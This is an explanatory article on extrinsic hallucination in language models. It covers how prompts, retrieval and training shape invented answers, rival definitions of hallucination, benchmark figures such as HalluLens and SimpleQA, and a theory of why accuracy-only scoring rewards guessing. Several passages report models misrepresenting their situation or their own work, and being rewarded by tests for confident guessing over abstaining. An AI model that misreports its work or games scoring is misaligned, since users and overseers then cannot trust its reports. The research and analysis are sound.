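# Extrinsic hallucination in language models and how prompts can increase it

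## How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make statements that neither the text they are given (the prompt) nor their training data supports. This is called extrinsic hallucination. For example, a model might list a journal article that nobody wrote, or credit a chemist with a prize she never won, with no basis in either source. How often this happens depends on both the model and the prompt. The prompt's effect is easier to understand with some knowledge of what the model computes when it receives a question.

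### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction takes the form of a probability for every word that could come next. In their illustration, the fragment "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Add "all" to the fragment and the numbers change: "the" now has 0.77, "your" has 0.17, and "that" has dropped out of the top four. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

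To write, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, computes a fresh distribution and picks again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. The pick is usually partly random. A setting called temperature governs how often a less probable token wins, so the same prompt can produce a sound answer on one run and an invented one on the next. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

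$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(a_k \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}).$$

The prompt appears in every factor, so changing one word of it can affect every token of the answer. Each factor also includes the tokens already written. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) describes how a poor early token can spoil the rest of a response, because later tokens have to fit the text before them.

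Changing a few words of a prompt can change which next word the same model finds most likely. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability after "The capital of Germany is", "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. If the fragment is instead "In 1975 the capital of West Germany was", "Bonn" should become the most likely. In a novel in which France has annexed Germany, "Paris" becomes more likely than before. Words much further back can have the same effect. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar, where a model that used only the last few words would miss the setting, and "three course menu" would become a plausible continuation.

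A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. If the text so far is "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a very probable next word and "Darwin" a very probable one after that, since the training data contain many questions followed by answers. The "A:" makes an answer of some kind likely, whatever the question. Jurafsky and Martin also show a prompt for sorting film reviews that offers two choices, (P) for positive and (N) for negative, and ends with an opening parenthesis, so hardly anything except P or N is likely to follow. The wording of a prompt can therefore make an admission of ignorance improbable, regardless of the facts in question.

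### What goes into the prompt

In the sense that matters for hallucination, the prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. The question the user typed is often only a small part of it.

The system prompt comes first. It contains the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. The textbook's minimal version tells the model that it is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and should answer concisely and correctly. Real system prompts are far longer, and Claude's runs to thousands of tokens. The user message follows. Because the two can conflict, developers rank them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses three ranks. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its GPT-5 models, places system messages above those of outside developers, and developers' messages above users'. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly gives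 each instruction an authority level, with the higher level prevailing.

This complicates comparisons between published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the company's newer model misleads users about its own work. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard developer prompt that its products use to discourage such behaviour. It was reasonable to leave the prompt out to measure the model's baseline behaviour, but people using the products get the model with those instructions.

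The rest of the prompt is context, meaning the documents, examples and earlier conversation that come with the question. Context supplies facts and a pattern for the reply. Jurafsky and Martin note that worked examples, which researchers call demonstrations, can improve a model's performance even when their answers are incorrect, apparently because they mainly serve to convey the task and the format of the output. The prompt doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers fixed during training, so its effect ends with the conversation.

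### Learned knowledge and supplied material

An answer can therefore draw on the material in the prompt and on learned knowledge, meaning what the model can reproduce from training without being given a source. For example, a model probably uses learned knowledge to say where Darwin was born, but it should use the text of a contract pasted into the chat to answer questions about that contract.

The two are hard to tell apart from outside the model. As Brunello points out, nobody can map what a model has learned except by asking it questions and checking the answers. Researchers often settle for a rule about the output instead. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how models use the text they are given, counts a statement as contextual knowledge if the input entails it, and as parametric knowledge (from the model's parameters, or weights) if it does not. The rule is workable, but it counts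 both correctly remembered facts and pure inventions as parametric knowledge, and the study of hallucination depends on distinguishing them.

Retrieval is the usual remedy for gaps in learned knowledge. A program fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them. The reasons are practical: training stops at some date, and it seldom covers a company's internal files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ as an average over the documents $d$ that the retriever might return:

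$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q).$$

Suppose the retriever returns the right document 80% of the time and an irrelevant one otherwise, and the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 from the right document and 0.3 from the irrelevant one. The total is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. Reverse the retriever's odds and the total falls to 0.42. If the model would have been right half the time with no document at all, retrieval has now made it worse. (Many products paste several documents into one prompt, so the formula is a simplification.)

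Giving a model the right document does not guarantee a correct answer. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four datasets and found that supporting documents made consistently correct answers more common for every model, but in some cases the added text led models to guess at random. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models also often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

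In many current systems, the model can run searches. It writes a search command, another program runs it, and the results go back into the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a search for "Front Row" finds no such page and returns a list of similar titles. The model then searches for "Front Row (software)" and answers from that page. A model can also invent an answer after a failed search, because it continues from the search results as it would from any other text in the prompt.

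### What training adds

Developers first pretrain a large language model on trillions of tokens of text. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct token more probable. The pretrained model can continue text plausibly, but it doesn't necessarily answer the prompt. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses.

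In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of the preferred one. Jurafsky and Martin give some pairs adapted from a public dataset. For "What is malaria?" the preferred response quotes a definition from a US health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for malaria, which the training data cover well, but on an obscure subject it would favour a guess. In another pair, on whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred response falsely states that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. It was compared only with the rejected response, "Yes". The last stage rewards answers that a program can check automatically, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and teaches models to write out their reasoning before answering.

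No stage of training adds a step that looks up a sentence's source. The model produces true and invented sentences by the same procedure, and both are fluent because next-token prediction trains fluency most directly. An invented citation with a plausible author, journal and year fits the surrounding text about as well as a real one. Confident phrasing is no better as a guide to accuracy, because models use words like "definitely" even when they are wrong.

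### Counting inventions

Instead of inventing an answer, a model can abstain by saying that the answer is unknown, that the request cannot be met, or that its premise is false. A hallucination rate is the share of responses, or of individual claims, judged to be hallucinated. The choice between counting responses and counting claims can greatly affect the rate, as can the way abstentions are counted.

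OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 report, gives both kinds of rate for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI checked claims against the web, so the rates measure factual error, which is broader than extrinsic hallucination.

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Responses with at least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
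| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 has a very slightly lower error rate per claim but a slightly higher one per response. The rate per response depends partly on length. If each claim has probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, then a response with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The o3 responses averaged 7.7 correct claims, or nearly nine claims in total. At an error rate of 12.7% per claim, the formula gives about a 70% chance that a response contains an error. The measured rate of 22% is much lower, partly because it excludes minor errors and perhaps also because errors cluster in a few responses. Still, a prompt that draws longer answers can raise the error rate per response without making any single claim less reliable.

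Abstention matters even more on short factual questions. OpenAI tested its small models on a set of these, SimpleQA, without web access. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and left about half the questions unanswered. The two models had about the same amount of knowledge, but o4-mini nearly always guessed instead of abstaining.

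*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall, calculates the hallucination rate differently, as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. By that definition, the same SimpleQA answers would give rates of about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. In the benchmark's own results from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

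The choice of test questions also affects the measured hallucination rate. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and warned that the resulting rates should be far higher than in ordinary use. Some published rates are hard to interpret at all. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate in the model's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. OpenAI attributed changes in its scores to noise between test runs and to fixes. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items. If there were 500 items, the two rates would correspond to 21 and 10 errors.

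At this scale, responses are usually labeled by a model judge, a language model that labels another model's responses. Judges need checking against human labels because, as *Task Matters* (2025) warns, a judge's learned knowledge can bias its verdicts, so it may accept a falsehood that it has also learned. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people assess claims independently and found 75% agreement with its judge. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people had. This is somewhat reassuring, but disagreement on a quarter of the labels could easily obscure small differences between prompts.

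### Two ways for a prompt to raise the rate

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes of hallucination into data, training and inference, and places sensitivity to the prompt under inference, the stage when the model generates its answer. One of its examples is GPT-3, an early model, which produced fluent but fabricated prescriptions from incomplete clinical prompts. It is unclear whether the gaps disrupted a task the model could otherwise do, or whether the prompts lacked information that any correct prescription would need.

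OpenAI tested how models respond to unanswerable prompts by removing the charts from questions about charts. The correct response was to point out that the chart was missing. Instead, o3 misrepresented the situation in 87% of its responses, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. Neither model could have answered the questions, so the difference reflects how often each one abstained.

Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answerable questions wrong. One experimenter adds a line demanding confident answers, and the errors rise to 20. Another keeps the original wording but replaces 20 of the questions with ones about things that do not exist. The model still gets 8 of the remaining 80 wrong and invents answers to 12 of the new ones, for a total of 20. Both experimenters could report that their prompts doubled the hallucination rate, but only the first has shown that a prompt made the model worse at questions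 it could answer. So when a kind of prompt is followed by more invented content, we have to ask whether it made the model less reliable or asked for something the model could not support.

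## What counts as intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

To count hallucinations, a researcher has to compare a model's statements with a reference, which could be the text in the prompt, the training data or the facts of the world. Different studies have used each of these and called the result a hallucination rate. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows why the choice matters with a prompt that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. A model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

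The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summarization. Their meanings have since shifted, so a statement that is extrinsic under a 2020 definition can be intrinsic under a 2025 one.

### Judging a statement against the source

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a favourable term for programs that fill in plausible detail in an image. Researchers in machine translation later used it for fluent output unrelated to the original sentence.

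Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished two kinds of hallucination in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. One of the news articles they used reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summary that called Khan a former mayor contained an intrinsic hallucination, because it wrongly combined a name and an office that were both in the article. A summary that called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith contained an extrinsic one, because no Nigel appears in the article. Another summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but this was also an extrinsic hallucination because the article didn't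 mention the year.

Maynez and colleagues measured how common each kind was in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had a summary from each of four systems, plus the introductory sentence a journalist had written. Three annotators marked the hallucinations in every summary. Of the summaries from the most faithful system, 64.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination and 16.9% an intrinsic one. Intrinsic hallucinations were less common in the journalists' sentences, at 7.4%, but extrinsic ones were more common, at 73.1%.

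The journalists were drawing on background knowledge to introduce an article to readers, so their additions don't suggest that they were less reliable than the software. In a second round, annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. They skipped the journalists' sentences because these were presumably true. Additions by 2020 summarization systems were therefore usually false, but an addition doesn't have to be false to count as an extrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues thought additions were acceptable if they were true and improved the summary.

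Ji and colleagues gave the definition that became standard, in which content is extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. In their extrinsic example, the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention. They note that such additions can be true and even helpful, and that researchers tolerate them more in casual dialogue than in summaries. Applied strictly, this definition has some strange results. For example, Ji and colleagues count a real person's email address as a hallucination if a model reproduces it from its training data, because the address is not in the source.

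### Factuality and faithfulness

Chatbots often answer without a source document, so definitions that compare a response with its source are hard to apply. For this situation, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distinguishing factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes claims that nobody can verify. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the response's own logic.

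Their factuality class includes contradictions, such as the claim that Edison invented the telephone, and fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The faithfulness class is very broad and covers a model that answers a question it was asked to translate, a summary that changes the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to a mountain range, and a model that divides 8 by 2 and gets 3 while solving an equation.

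This scheme suits users, who mostly want to know whether an answer is true and does what they asked, but it is less suitable for studying invention. A division error probably has little in common with an invented tiger, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes reasoning errors from hallucination because they reflect a different ability. The classes also overlap, since a summary that misreports an accurate passage is usually both unfaithful and false.

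Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, object that the scheme automatically treats a true answer as faithful. In their example, the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but ignores the text. The objection seems unfair to Huang and colleagues, whose category of context inconsistency covers this case. A bigger problem is that the factuality class groups falsehoods a model has learned with falsehoods it has made up. A model that repeats a myth from thousands of web pages is reproducing its training data accurately. Better data may fix that error, but would not necessarily fix a made-up falsehood like the tiger example.

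Huang and colleagues also changed the older definition slightly, restating extrinsic content as content that neither the source nor external knowledge bases can verify. The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary would no longer qualify, because anyone can look it up.

### Judging a statement against the training data

The blog post *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) uses "in-context hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the supplied text, and "extrinsic hallucination" for output that is not grounded in the pretraining data. Searching those data for every answer is impractical, so Weng treats them as a proxy for world knowledge. In practice, this means a model should give verifiable facts and indicate when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The approximation is reasonable but fails wherever the training data are wrong or out of date.

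Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) dropped the approximation in *HalluLens*, at least in their definition. Three of them, including Ji, had also worked on the 2022 survey. They call a statement an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input. Factual error is a separate problem that may accompany either one.

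Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Olympics. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023. In December 2024, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers 2021, in Tokyo. This is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it isn't a hallucination under their definition because it agrees with the training data. Now suppose a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

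On the same principle, Bang and colleagues reclassified TruthfulQA, which many researchers had used to measure hallucination, as a test of factuality, because the errors it detects often come from human falsehoods that models learned in training. They also argue that hallucination and factual errors have different remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge. Retrieval can correct an outdated answer, but it doesn't train the model to abstain.

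*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, applies the training-data standard even to true answers. For a set of training examples $X$, a statement $s$ is a factual hallucination if

$$\forall x \in X:\ x \not\models s,$$

meaning that no example in the set entails or supports it. A lucky guess is then a hallucination, which seems right, since the same habit of guessing will produce falsehoods elsewhere. But taken literally, the formula also condemns a sound inference from two documents when neither would be enough alone.

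The redefinition in HalluLens also broadened the category of intrinsic hallucination. In the 2022 survey, an intrinsic hallucination had to contradict the source, but Bang and colleagues also include content that the input doesn't support. The correct year in the Goldsmith summary, which was extrinsic in 2020, therefore becomes intrinsic. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) use the new definition in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, so their measure of intrinsic hallucination includes true statements that the supplied documents don't support.

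Other researchers have mixed the definitions, so readers can't tell from the label alone what a study counted. Hajji and colleagues attribute the training-data definition to the 2022 survey, but that survey judged outputs against the source. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality", which combines two criteria that Bang and colleagues had separated.

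### How HalluLens measures extrinsic hallucination

Bang and colleagues could not search the training data of commercial models, so they wrote questions whose answers the models had almost certainly seen and questions about things no model could have seen. They tested 13 models from around 2024 on three tasks.

PreciseWikiQA consists of short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model generates 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, with a new set for each evaluation so that developers can't train on the test. The pages come in equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty, which Bang and colleagues estimated from each page's importance within Wikipedia. They assume that advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, so they count an abstention as a false refusal and a wrong or unverifiable answer as a hallucination. The main hallucination rate is the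 share of wrong answers among the questions a model attempts. The model that judged the answers was about 96% accurate, and about 3% of the reference answers in a sample were wrong.

The fourth column below shows wrong answers as a share of all questions, calculated by multiplying the published figures. The last column comes from the task on nonexistent things.

| Model | Questions declined | Wrong, among questions attempted | Wrong, among all questions | Nonexistent things accepted as real |
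| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o and the small Llama model have similar published hallucination rates, which measure wrong answers as a share of attempted questions. But GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 43% of all the questions and the small Llama to only 8%, because the Llama model declined most of them. GPT-4o also got far more right, 53% against 9%. This matters for experiments on prompts because if a new instruction made the small Llama attempt every question, and it was still wrong on 48% of its attempts, the number of invented answers would rise nearly sixfold while the published rate stayed the same.

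LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for an answer of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits each response into separate claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims, the highest share of any model, and 38% of Mistral Nemo's, the lowest. A model could do well on this measure by writing very little, so Bang and colleagues also score the number of supported claims, up to 32. They did not use web search because the web contains facts newer than the training data. The automatic verdicts matched human ones in only 76.8% of cases, so I would not rely on small differences between models.

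NonExistentRefusal contains requests for information about things that do not exist. For 8,000 of the prompts, Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines into names like "Penapis lusitanica". For another 1,950, language models made up businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of responses that treat the thing as real.

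All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the made-up businesses, events and products. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the others, while Llama 3.1 405B, the best model on both, accepted 11% and 2%. Perhaps a recombined Latin name is harder to doubt because it looks like thousands of real ones.

Agnimo and colleagues note that the false acceptance rate measures failure to abstain and doesn't directly identify fabricated statements. The models' responses support this. A Claude model described a nonexistent plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently provide. The Gemma models avoided inventing medicines by refusing to discuss any medicine, real or not. A low false acceptance rate can therefore come from general caution as well as from an ability to recognize unfamiliar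 names.

### Can anyone check the training data?

Fan and colleagues accept the HalluLens definition but doubt that anyone can apply it to long, open-ended answers. A model may have learned a fact from another document, so a conflict with Wikipedia doesn't prove a conflict with the training data. A response about Cyclone Bejisa might include an accurate detail from a local newspaper that Wikipedia omits, and LongWiki would count it as unsupported. The problem is smaller for PreciseWikiQA, where each question has one short answer, but a wrong answer could still come from an unreliable web page in the training data.

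They instead instruct the model to cite a source for each factual claim. A model judge then looks for the source and reads its full text, including PDFs. It labels the claim a hallucination if it cannot find the source or the source doesn't support the claim. In one of their examples, a model correctly cites the paper on SimpleQA but describes the questions as time-sensitive, although SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. A judge that only checked whether the paper exists would have missed this error. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the reference was sound and 88% of the time about whether it supported the content.

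Citations make the test practical, but they also change what it measures. A verified quotation shows that a document supports the claim, but it is only indirect evidence that the model learned the claim from that document. A model could also remember a fact correctly and attribute it to the wrong paper. A prompt that asks for citations also gives the model something extra to invent. For coding questions, where citations are unusual, Fan and colleagues instead check whether the packages and functions in the answer exist.

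Liu and colleagues propose to keep the various standards and require researchers to state which one they are using. In their framework, a researcher specifies a reference world $W$, which might be a document, a database or the actual world, and a policy $P$ for resolving conflicts between sources. For an input $x$, each claim $c$ in the output $y$ is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

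$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\ T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}.$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output and $T$ assigns their truth values. This would make published rates easier to compare, but the framework doesn't cover the older definitions quite as neatly as Liu and colleagues suggest. If a source doesn't address a claim, the natural value is "unknown", and an unknown claim is not a hallucination. The framework therefore excludes the classic extrinsic hallucination, unless the researcher also stipulates that anything missing from the source is false.

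### Four statements under five definitions

The examples so far include a true addition to a summary (the year 2016), an outdated answer (the Tokyo Olympics) and a misreported date (the Ebola vaccine). In a fourth example, from NonExistentRefusal, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, and the model describes its unique collections of novels. In the table, the model's training data is assumed to have included the year of the London election.

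| Definition | True addition to a summary | Outdated answer | Invented bookshop | Misreported date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source-relative (Maynez and colleagues; Ji and colleagues) | Extrinsic | No source to judge against | No source to judge against | Intrinsic |
| Factuality and faithfulness (Huang and colleagues) | No factuality hallucination; faithfulness unclear | Factuality: contradiction | Factuality: fabrication | Faithfulness: context inconsistency |
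| World knowledge as proxy (Weng) | None | None in principle, extrinsic in practice | Extrinsic | In-context |
| Training data (Bang and colleagues) | Intrinsic | None, but a factual error | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Citation check (Fan and colleagues) | None if a cited source gives the year | None if a cited source supports it | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Only the misreported date is a hallucination in every row. The invented bookshop is one in every row except the source-relative definition, because there is no source text to compare it with. Ji and colleagues mention that some work on question answering treats world knowledge as the source. The bookshop would then be extrinsic and the Tokyo answer intrinsic.

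The true addition is the most awkward case because it is extrinsic, intrinsic or no hallucination at all, depending on the row. For studying prompts, it is probably most useful to reserve "intrinsic" for statements that misreport the supplied material and "extrinsic" for statements that neither that material nor the training data support. Under these definitions, the true addition is neither, and only the bookshop is extrinsic.

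### Why the definition matters for prompts

Suppose a model summarizes a user's article in five claims, all from the article. The user then asks for a fuller version with some background for foreign readers, and the model adds five true claims from what it learned in training. Under the source-relative definition, the share of hallucinated claims rises from zero to 50%, even though the model has made no mistakes. Almost any response that did what the user asked would have raised the rate. The journalists in the 2020 study had a rate of 73.1% for much the same reason.

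A source-relative measure is still appropriate for some prompts. If the user tells the model to rely only on the article, adding background knowledge breaks the instruction, even when that knowledge is true. But when a prompt invites additions, a source-relative rate is not evidence that the prompt made the model invent things.

Under the training-data definition, true additions that the model learned in training don't count as extrinsic hallucinations. The experimenter must therefore show that an answer went beyond both the text in the prompt and what the model had learned. Brunello observed that only questioning the model can reveal what it has learned. One practical design is to ask each question several times in plain wording and keep only the questions that the model answers correctly every time. If it then gives invented answers when the wording changes, missing knowledge is an unlikely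 explanation.

A prompt can also increase factual errors without increasing hallucinations in this sense. When asked for the latest champion or the current minister, a model without web access may give an outdated answer that was correct when its training data ended. Huang and colleagues would count this as a factuality hallucination, but Bang and colleagues would not.

The same ambiguity makes large published effects hard to interpret. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing prompts raised the mean score for extrinsic hallucination from 25.11 to 82.15. Depending on the standard the judge applied, a rise like that could reflect additions to the supplied text or claims with no basis in training. Prompts about nonexistent things avoid most of this difficulty. For example, no training document describes the Storyhouse bookshop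 in Hong Kong, so any details a model gives about its stock are invented, and the model should have abstained.

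## Why a model invents an answer instead of abstaining

A model that has no information about a subject often invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research for general readers, describes a chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the lead author, and three different titles for his dissertation, all of them incorrect.

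In the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, later revised for *Nature*, Kalai and his three co-authors argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. Kalai and two of the co-authors worked at OpenAI. They count any plausible falsehood as an error, and their theory assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods. The data therefore don't support any of the errors, so factual error and extrinsic hallucination coincide here.

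### Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a pretrained model's error rate at judging sets a lower bound on its error rate at writing.

Take a set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. A language model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. To turn the model into a classifier, label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then test the classifier on a mixture in which half the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. Call the share of items it mislabels $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". The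 theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The second term, $|V|/|E|$, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of the items, there are 100 errors for every valid text, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The model must then produce errors at least 18% of the time.

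The proof treats the two kinds of mislabeled text separately. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. That text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model has given it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Very little of that total can go to valid texts, because there are few of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest has to go to errors.

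Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, the algorithm could improve the model's predictions by scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down together, so it would not yet have reached an optimum. A model with a large $\delta$ can escape the floor. For example, a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. It gives all its probability to a response that is uncommon in the training data, so its $\delta$ is large and the theorem still holds. The floor therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues expect a model that later learns to stop hallucinating to become poorly calibrated in this sense.

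### Facts that appear only once

Some things are easy to classify. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognize a misspelled word it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, and nothing about a stranger's name indicates the date. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler floor: the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The full statement subtracts $\delta$ and some terms that are small for large training sets, and holds with a probability of at least 99%.)

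The theorem uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. By Turing's estimate, the next such statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone who isn't in the data, and the model has no information about that person's birthday. Models may also forget facts they have seen only once, but the theorem doesn't depend on this. A model that memorized all 200 single mentions would have the same minimum error rate, because those mentions serve only to estimate how much is missing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, so the estimate isn't unduly pessimistic.

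The capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, so the floor on errors about them is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Most titles of books and articles also appear several times, because authors publicize their work, so the floor for references should be low too. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

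Trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two, illustrate this second cause of error. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so even with more training data it can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models can use far more context, but they too can fail on facts that their training data cover well.

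### Why guessing pays

Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, since most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

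Now suppose that an error costs three points. The expected score for the same guess is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6,$$

so the model should abstain. In general, if an error costs $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has a positive expected score only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

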